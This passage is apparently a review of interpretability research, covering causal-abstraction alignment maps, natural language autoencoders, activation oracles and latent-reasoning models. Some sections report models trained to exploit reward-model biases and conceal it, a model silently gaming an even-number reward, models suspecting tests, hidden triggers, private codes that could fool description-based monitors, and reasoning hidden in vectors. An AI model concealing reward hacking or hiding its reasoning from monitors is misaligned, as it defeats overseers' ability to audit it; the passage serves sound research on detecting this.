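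Linear maps are also less restrictive than they seem. In the multiplication routine, the product is a weighted sum of the three values in the registers, so a linear map can re-describe them as 156, 12, 2. This reading passes the interchange test. If 156 is replaced with 121, from the multiplication of 11 by 11, converting back gives 6.35…, 12, 2, and interpolation turns these values into exactly 121.

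The claim that 156 is already in the middle of the machine therefore passes the test with a linear map, as does the claim that the middle holds three small products. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the same two causal models can sometimes be aligned in more than one way. But the intervention set the first register to 6.35…, a value the routine could never produce from whole-number factors. We have seen that the last step would convert this state into 121, but that isn't evidence that an ordinary run goes through a state representing the product.

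In November 2026, some of the researchers behind the theorem published a follow-up that raised a more serious problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can connect two unrelated parts of a hidden state. In the paper's thought experiment, someone adds one neuron to a language model that has learned English grammar. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior.

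Suppose the neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and that the model's own signal for grammatical number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Re-describe these two numbers by their sum and their difference:

| | Gender neuron | Number signal | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

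After the interchange the number signal is 1, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The gender neuron affects nothing, and the model would never write "the woman are" without the interchange, but this result makes it look as though the model had a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. The map is only a rotation, apart from scale.

The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found one for gender and verbs in an actual model, Pythia 1B, without adding a neuron. They prove that linear maps can produce such features whenever one direction in the hidden states separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

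The second example looked more plausible than the rule about feminine subjects. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation achieved this reliably. It concentrated the effect in two dimensions of the hidden state, but removing both reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average.

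The small drop isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but other evidence suggests the same thing. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The researchers could also use the first direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, so the same method would have supported an absurd algorithm in which carrying adds some other number. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

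That last comparison suggests a better requirement than linearity. In an ordinary run, a state that represents a plural subject should already be one from which the network goes on to produce a plural verb. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* instead limits how far a map can stretch hidden states. That limit would exclude some parasites but not the gender example, because a rotation doesn't stretch anything.

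### Natural vehicles and independent content

Another proposal is to accept only natural states as vehicles of content, excluding gerrymandered ones such as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". Chalmers doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could exclude them. Exact agreement between the algorithm and the detailed system under interventions doesn't provide that distinction either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement alone does not show where in the detailed system each of the algorithm's variables is.

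We don't need a general theory of naturalness, however, to see that some descriptions fit a network's later layers better than others. The last step of the second circuit reads D₂ but not D₁. In the thought experiment about grammar, no layer reads the gender neuron. A description that assigns a single variable to something later steps read and something they don't misses a difference in how the network uses them.

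One could go further and require that an independent theory of content settle what the states represent before anyone asks which algorithm the network carries out. Theories based on use and history give sensible answers here. A network with random connections has no history of learning or selection to give its states functions, and no later process uses the gender neuron's activity. On these theories, neither has the content that a clever alignment map would assign to it.

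The drawback is that causal abstraction no longer explains where content comes from. The other theories may still need it, though. To apply a theory based on consumers, researchers have to identify the signal that a consumer responds to, and they may need an alignment map to find it if a trained network spreads its variables over many units. Geiger and colleagues make the related point that the algorithmic description helps to divide a system into its causally relevant variables. Researchers can still use the two kinds of theory to check each other, since a proposed variable is more credible if an interchange intervention shows its effect and the network's ordinary processing shows that something uses it.

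### New inputs

The remaining proposal is to test whether an alignment still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. It had done very well on new sentences with familiar names, so held-out examples of the same kind are too easy a test.

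Geiger and colleagues regard generalisation as the main reason to care which maps we allow. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed. If a child can compare shapes and faces by the method of the first circuit, and can also tell "up" from "down", we would expect the child to manage shapes and arrows as well. Only the part that compares the second pair has to handle new inputs, and its result goes to the same place as before. The second circuit is equivalent to the first under translation, but it would need a new way of getting from all four inputs to D₂, which involves sixteen combinations instead of four.

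There is some evidence that alignment maps can help predict how language models behave on new versions of a task. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which a model judged whether a price lay between two others. Researchers used linear maps to locate variables in the model, and these variables helped to predict whether it would still succeed when, for example, the prices were in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A map that was only a lookup table could hardly help with such predictions.

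But testing generalisation won't expose every parasitic description. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects is likely to work for new nouns too, so interchanges based on it could keep succeeding. The false rule does fail when compared with the model's output, because it predicts "the woman are" and the model doesn't write that. Checking the output doesn't help with addition, because the model carries correctly on new sums, as the proposed algorithm predicts, whether or not researchers have found the part responsible.

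New inputs can also affect whether we say a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces correctly except that it treats a smile followed by a frown as a match. The first circuit, whose switch means "the faces match", describes the network almost perfectly, and on that description the network misrepresents those faces. A rival circuit, whose switch means "the faces match, or a smile comes before a frown", describes it perfectly, with no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues observe that calling the state a misrepresentation depends on preferring the less accurate description. They suggest that the preference may be justified by simplicity, or by the fact that the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. If further training removes the exception but leaves the rest of the comparison unchanged, the first circuit was the better guide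 to what the network was learning to do.

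## Programs trained to turn hidden states into sentences

An alignment map turns a hidden state into another list of numbers, which somebody still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder turns the state into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrower form, here a few short paragraphs of text. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the hidden state. Another, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the state from that description alone, and neither model is given labels for what the state means.

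### Training on the round trip

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's words. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network in most experiments.

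Call the activation h (scaled to length 1), the description z and the rebuilt activation R(z). Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which means that training makes it more likely to write the kind of description that led to a good reconstruction.

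When the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because a language model has not been trained on activations in the place of words. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, with a penalty to keep the verbalizer's style from changing too much.

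Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so the reconstructor could recover about a third of the variance from what the passage itself reveals. This isn't surprising, because the reconstructor consists of most of a language model. Given text close to the original passage, it will compute something close to the original activation. A verbalizer could therefore score well by quoting the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see some quoting, but descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens, too few to quote many of the passages in full.

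### Editing the description

The researchers also used the method to change what a model wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written anything, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ = R(edited) − R(original), and added it to the model's activation at that one position:

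h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its commonest endings. It worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning of the rhyme.

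Adding "mouse" to a description might only make the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, although the edit had not named any number. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

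Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept these results but think they support less than Anthropic's researchers suggest. The model may have responded to the edit as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice of number, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition to answer in a certain way. They seem right that the experiment doesn't show the state is a belief. But if a state affects the model as a sentence about penalties would, it is a good candidate for having content about penalties, whether or not it is a belief.

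### What good reconstruction shows

A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, since the reconstructor has no other input. Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show much more, because a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly. They imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to identify the state, the claim about the model's decision could be false without lowering the score.

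The multiplication routine gives a cleaner case. Suppose the hidden state is the triple 6, 12, 2, and the reconstructor knows the routine and knows that both factors have two digits. It could rebuild the triple perfectly from any of these descriptions:

- The machine is multiplying 12 by 13.
- The three small products are 6, 12 and 2.
- The answer will be 156.

One sentence is about the input, one about the state and one about the output, and all three score 1. The last, "156", allows a perfect reconstruction because 12 and 13 are the only two-digit numbers with that product. So a defender of the latent-information account can't use that reconstruction to show that the triple already represented 156.

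The words don't even have to have their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this in a few lines. Let σ be any reversible way of exchanging one text for another, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Have the verbalizer write σ(z) instead of z, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it starts. The rebuilt activation is then

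R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z),

exactly as before. Every score based on reconstruction stays the same, although every description of a rabbit now describes a mouse. No score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader who takes the words at face value will learn the truth.

The Anthropic team knew that nothing in the objective keeps the text meaningful. In early runs without the training on summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising. To look for a private code in the finished versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then measured how well the reconstructor did with the altered text. The scores fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to a few sentences lowered the scores much more, but both changes also remove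 information.

These tests are good at detecting a code that depends on exact wording or order, but less good at detecting a swap of meanings, because a paraphrase of a sentence about a mouse is still about a mouse. The steering experiments help detect such a swap. If "mouse" had stood for rabbits in the verbalizer and reconstructor's code, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description should not have made Opus 4.6 write about mice. The later layers of Opus 4.6 were not involved in training the verbalizer and reconstructor, so they provide an independent check on what a word stands for, at least for the few words the researchers edited.

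Another check is to use a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also does. Denamganaï tried this with autoencoders that Anthropic released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and tested how well each reconstructor could use the descriptions to pick out a true account of a conversation. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor sometimes did better than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor had developed some conventions of their own.

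Reconstruction also fails to reward some of the information in a description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, which is worth one bit. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and the average of the possible directions is zero with or without the description, so its expected squared error is 2 either way. Lek and colleagues therefore trained a version whose reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description.

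### False statements

Many of the statements verbalizers produce are false. In the rabbit example, some descriptions quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and that most false statements were at least related to the text. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

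They then deleted single statements from the descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. On average, removing a true statement worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but relevant statement worsened it more than removing an irrelevant one. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference might be expected to lower it. Šekrst and Geld suggest, plausibly, that the reconstructor responds to how close the words bring it to the activation, and that true statements about a text usually bring it closest.

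Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had a judge model compare each statement the autoencoders produced with the text behind the activation. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the statements were unsupported or contradicted. When the researchers trained their own versions on three open models, unsupported statements and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's team had found that the rate of false statements stayed flat in its Claude versions.

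An "unsupported" statement can be a correct one about what the model is about to write, if the text so far doesn't imply it, but many unsupported statements are wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man called Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as "Gellell", and then his name as Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, but the text does give somebody's real name, and "Gellell" and "Ellzell" seem to be garbled versions of "Grizzell".

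A judge model that read only descriptions of this quality, from the same four autoencoders, could still pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Denamganaï set a harder task. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and eight false ones that each changed one or two details, and a judge model had to find the true one. On a scale where 0 is the score with descriptions of the wrong conversations and 100 is perfect, a judge that read the right descriptions scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. A judge that read the conversation itself scored 92 or more. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, Qwen's descriptions scored between 58 and 74. The descriptions are therefore much better at identifying which conversation a state came from than at getting the details of that conversation right.

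### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true description may be true only because of what the verbalizer already knows. Li and colleagues designed several experiments around this possibility. They found that activations added little or nothing to a second model's answers about currencies and similar facts. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from the input or by questioning the model. If a verbalizer reads "United States" in an activation and adds "dollar" from its own knowledge, its answer conveys no privileged information.

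In one of their experiments, they trained a separate program to turn activations back into the input text, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. On average, Llama 3 did as well as the verbalizer that read the activations directly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats text inversion as a general difficulty in testing such decoders, since a decoder can recover the input text and answer from that alone.

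To rule it out, Li and colleagues trained the target model on made-up biographies that gave each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. Then they gave the model only a person's name and asked the verbalizer about the person. The verbalizer had never been given the biographies, so a right answer would have to come from the activations or from a lucky or educated guess.

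In one version of the biographies, the facts fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, both the names and the facts were fantasy. The verbalizer, trained by the better of two methods, named the right country 72 per cent of the time in the stereotyped version but only 3 per cent of the time in the shuffled one. Its score on the shuffled version rose when the researchers marked its answers against the original facts, which the target model had never learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names. It got nothing right in the fantasy version, but this is weaker evidence, because it could hardly be expected to produce words it had never seen.

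The researchers therefore taught the verbalizer the fantasy world as well. It now averaged 24 per cent over the six kinds of fact. But when they gave it activations from a model that had never learned about the fantasy world, it averaged 27 per cent. If the verbalizer had been reporting only what those activations contained, any correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied directly to this study. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their oracles had much more varied training than the verbalizers Li and colleagues tested, including predicting the words before or after the point an activation came from. On their own version of the shuffled biographies, oracles for three open models reached about 14 per cent, up from about 5 per cent without training. An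 oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

The researchers also tested models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. The design of these tests matters more than the scores, because each oracle was trained on the original model and the secrets were put only into separate copies. The oracle could not have learned the secrets during training, so at least some of the information in its answers must have come from the activations. The oracles were wrong most of the time, and gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

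Anthropic's main auditing test lacks this safeguard. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind such habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without one.

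But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights also contained whatever that model had learned from the documents. It might have recognised the chocolate and supplied the explanation itself. A difference between layers counts against this. A verbalizer trained on activations from near the middle of the network mentioned the biases of reward models, while verbalizers for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. If they all started with the same knowledge, the difference came from the activations or from what training on each layer brought out. Whether the secret came from the activation or the verbalizer's weights matters little to an auditor, since it is the audited model's secret either way, but it is crucial to the question of what the hidden state contained.

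Using a copy of the target model as the verbalizer has an advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the inserted activation passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can already read it. If so, the verbalizer reads the state with copies of the layers that use it in the target, which would be a better reason to trust its sentences than that they match what we expect. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read activations from Llama 3, it averaged only about 8 per cent on the factual questions, although it could answer most of them from the text. Sharing the target's machinery and knowledge helps a copy read the state, but also makes its reports hard to check.

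The most useful test would involve a fact that is in the activation, matters to the model's behaviour and can't be learned from the conversation. Denamganaï tried such a test by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a hint, then running it again without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. So a state can carry information that is missing from both the conversation and the description.

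### Chalmers on beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the ambitious goal of identifying a system's propositional attitudes, which are ways of relating to a proposition, such as believing, desiring or supposing it. Most methods look for parts of a system that represent concepts, such as Texas. He points out that a list of active concepts doesn't settle which proposition the system is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war beginning may believe that one has begun, want one to begin or merely be supposing it.

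Chalmers wants researchers to build a thought logger, a program that takes a full specification of an AI system and lists its attitudes over time. A log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The logger needs a theory of what gives states their content in order to turn the system's numbers into such entries. Chalmers thinks a good theory will probably appeal both to the information a state carries and to how the system uses it. It may also have to appeal to the system's surroundings, since many philosophers think a state is about water only if it has the right connection to water.

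He wrote before natural language autoencoders existed, and complained that probes can only look for propositions that researchers have thought of in advance. A verbalizer doesn't have this limitation. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user long before the switch. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They probably wouldn't have thought to probe for this.

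Attitudes are a harder problem. In safety tests, verbalizers wrote sentences like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" when Claude had not said so. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate mostly fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would have been the same if the state registered only that a prompt looked artificial. The verbalizer learned to write from summaries of what a model might be "thinking about", so phrases like "this feels like" may come from its training rather than from the state.

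### Does a state need sentence-like content?

A sentence can translate something that doesn't have the parts and order of a sentence. A sailor who looks at a chart and says "the harbour is north of the lighthouse" has translated part of the chart correctly, although nothing on the chart is a subject or a verb. The translation is correct if the sentence is true whenever that part of the chart is accurate. Some philosophers hold that thinking uses a "language of thought", made up of sentence-like symbols, but Chalmers's proposal doesn't depend on this. It also covers a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate without containing anything like a sentence. In his view, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

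A fluent description is no evidence that the hidden state was like a sentence, but the description may be correct even if the state wasn't. Researchers can separately test whether a state distinguishes "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". Lek and colleagues used pairs of closely related texts like these and measured how much more probability a judge model gave to the right answer when it read the right description than when it read the description of the other text. The ratio was typically between 2 and 3 before reinforcement learning, and between 3 and 11 within a few hundred steps of training. The descriptions therefore convey at least some of the facts that distinguish texts on the same subject. Chalmers cites more direct evidence from probes. When a text says that Greg lives in Italy, the states for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in a particular part of the activation,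 so a probe can be used to identify who lives where.

Translation can also go wrong because a state's content is less definite than the sentence. The activation for the passage on Korean history may have indicated a royal chronicle without indicating which one. A verbalizer could write "some royal chronicle", but one trained on summaries full of specific examples tends to give a name. On this view, some false statements are definite versions of indefinite content. Researchers could test this by having the verbalizer describe the same activation many times. If the name changes between descriptions but the chronicle remains, the name probably came from the verbalizer. A detail that never changes could still come from the verbalizer, so researchers would also have to check that it disappears when they change the state.

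Other states may have content for which English has no words. Chalmers suggests that a thought logger might need new notation for propositions that neither we nor the system can express in a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a practical version of this worry about hidden triggers, which are inputs that someone has trained a model to misbehave on. Even when researchers can detect a trigger by other means, the model and a verbalizer made from a copy of it may both be unable to describe it.

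## Models that reason in hidden states before producing words

A verbalizer is an extra program that the model under study never uses, but a language model has its own decoder, which turns its last hidden state into a word. Most models that reason step by step use this decoder throughout, writing each step down and then reading it back. Researchers have also built models that go through many steps without writing anything and use the decoder only for the answer.

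### How a hidden state becomes a word

The decoder, or output step, is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The dot product of the hidden state with a token's row, which is a weighted sum, gives that token's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In symbols,

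P(next token) = softmax(Wh),

where h is the hidden state and W is the table. Suppose h is (2, 1) and there are only three words:

| Word | Row in W | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rabbit | 1, 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| habit | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.24 |
| house | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

The model picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, and uses it as the next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes written reasoning, or "chain of thought", as a long series of such choices, with the model having to re-read each one before it can continue. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so each choice passes on less than 16 bits. Later positions can also use the hidden states at earlier positions, but the chosen token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom one.

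### The logit lens

The table W can be applied to a hidden state from any layer, since all hidden states have the same length. The "logit lens", a technique from 2020, applies W to the earlier layers to show what the model would output if it stopped there ("logits" are the scores). On GPT-2, the early layers often give nonsense, the middle layers give words of roughly the right kind, and the later layers come close to the final prediction. The model seems to form a rough prediction and then refine it.

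*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. With one version of GPT-Neo, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper also describes "representational drift", in which different layers may represent the same feature differently. This can make the lens misleading. In the three-word example, suppose an earlier layer holds the state (2, 1) rotated by 90 degrees to (−1, 2), and a later layer rotates it back. At the earlier layer, the lens gives "house" the highest score, although the model will go on to produce "rabbit".

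The tuned lens corrects for drift with a small translator for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Each translator can only form weighted sums and add constants. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found it more reliable than the logit lens in tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Like any probe, a tuned lens may compute part of its answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state, but the paper's interventions suggest that it relies on features similar to those the model uses. Both lenses produce only probabilities for single tokens, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers to write sentences.

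### Feeding the vector back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, which leaves out the choice of a word during reasoning:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the hidden stretch.
2. It runs through all its layers and produces a last hidden state h.
3. It takes h itself as the next input, where it would normally take in the vector for a chosen token.
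4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, usually six in these experiments.
5. A closing marker returns it to ordinary output, and it writes the answer.

Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two fed-back vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining words. They stress that this trains a vector to help predict what comes after it, rather than to summarise the words it replaced.

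They used three sets of problems. GSM8k consists of school arithmetic problems in words. ProntoQA and ProsQA give rules about made-up categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and ask what follows. ProsQA has more false trails. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
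| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same staged training, with identical "pause" markers instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same staged training, with nothing in their place | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA and used an average of 14 tokens instead of 49. But the last two rows show that nearly all of this improvement came from the staged training. A pause marker is the same for every problem and passes no result from one step to the next. The fed-back vectors added much only on arithmetic.

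### Repeating a block of layers

A model can also do more work before each word by using the same layers again. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters in three parts. A prelude P converts the input x into vectors e. A recurrent block R then updates a state s, which starts as random numbers, r times over. Finally, a coda C turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

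e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i from 1 to r, p = C(sᵣ).

The prelude has two layers, the repeated block has four, and the coda has two. With 32 repeats, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model contains only eight. During training, the researchers varied the number of repeats at random, with an average of about 32. More repeats improved the finished model's results, and they helped more on GSM8k than on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions where the gains stopped after relatively few repeats. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares the two designs and notes that feeding vectors back lengthens the sequence a model has to process, while repeating layers does not.

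OpenAI may already use a mild form of layer repetition in a product. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that an anonymous source told the news site The Information that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in Astra, its September 2026 model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this, but said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. Hashim infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether repeating layers has anything to do with hiding a model's reasoning. The evidence about wholly hidden reasoning therefore comes from research models, most of which are small.

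### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues think Coconut's vectors can hold several possible next steps at once. To test this, they stopped the hidden reasoning early, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability it gave each continuation. In one ProsQA problem, four categories were one step from the starting point. After one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one step at a time.

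The example shows that the model could move away from the option it first favoured. It is weaker evidence that the model was searching, because any language model spreads its probabilities when the next word is uncertain. A model that had explored no alternatives could also give "lempus" a probability of 0.33.

There is a better argument in Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning by Superposition*, which proves that such a search is possible. The task is to decide which of two points one can reach from a starting point by following arrows. In a simplified version of the proof's construction, each point has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Let the arrows run from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and let the question be whether one can reach E or F from A. The fed-back vectors are then

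- at the start, A
- after one step, (A + B + C)/√3
- after two steps, (A + B + C + D + E)/√5.

The last vector's dot product with E's vector is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Its dot product with F's vector is 0, so the answer is E. A model that had to write down a single point after A might choose B, which leads only to D.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a network with two layers can solve the task in D steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of arrows needed to get from one point to another. In the best known result for written reasoning, a network of fixed depth takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. Both results give a number of steps that is enough to solve the task, so they don't rule out a faster method of written reasoning.

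A two-layer network trained to feed its vectors back as input outperformed a twelve-layer network that wrote out its steps. The smaller network's vectors encoded several branches, although the training examples contained only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of training. In that model, how strongly the network follows any one arrow stays limited, so it keeps exploring alternatives.

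### Steps that make no difference

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether trained models need these vectors. They used Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains a model's hidden reasoning to match that of a model that writes its steps. They stopped the hidden reasoning early and compared the resulting answer with the one the model gave after all six vectors. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their steps.

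Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in writing or after reasoning in vectors, so all three methods had the same training. On the two logic tasks, accuracy with vector reasoning was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with immediate answers. Even on arithmetic, vector reasoning raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one model, but lowered it by 2.4 in another and changed it by less than one point in the other two.

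This counts against the claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching in its vectors, but not against the proof. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that small GPT-2, which has twelve layers, may be able to do the search while reading the question. A two-layer network has far fewer layers in which to do this, so it is more likely to need the extra steps.

Visual models show a similar pattern. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four designs that produce hidden vectors while answering questions about pictures. On each test, at least one uninformative replacement for the vectors left accuracy roughly unchanged. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that even random noise made little difference in most cases. Setting the vectors close to zero did make one variant break down and repeat itself, but we would not expect repetition from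 the loss of a particular piece of reasoning.

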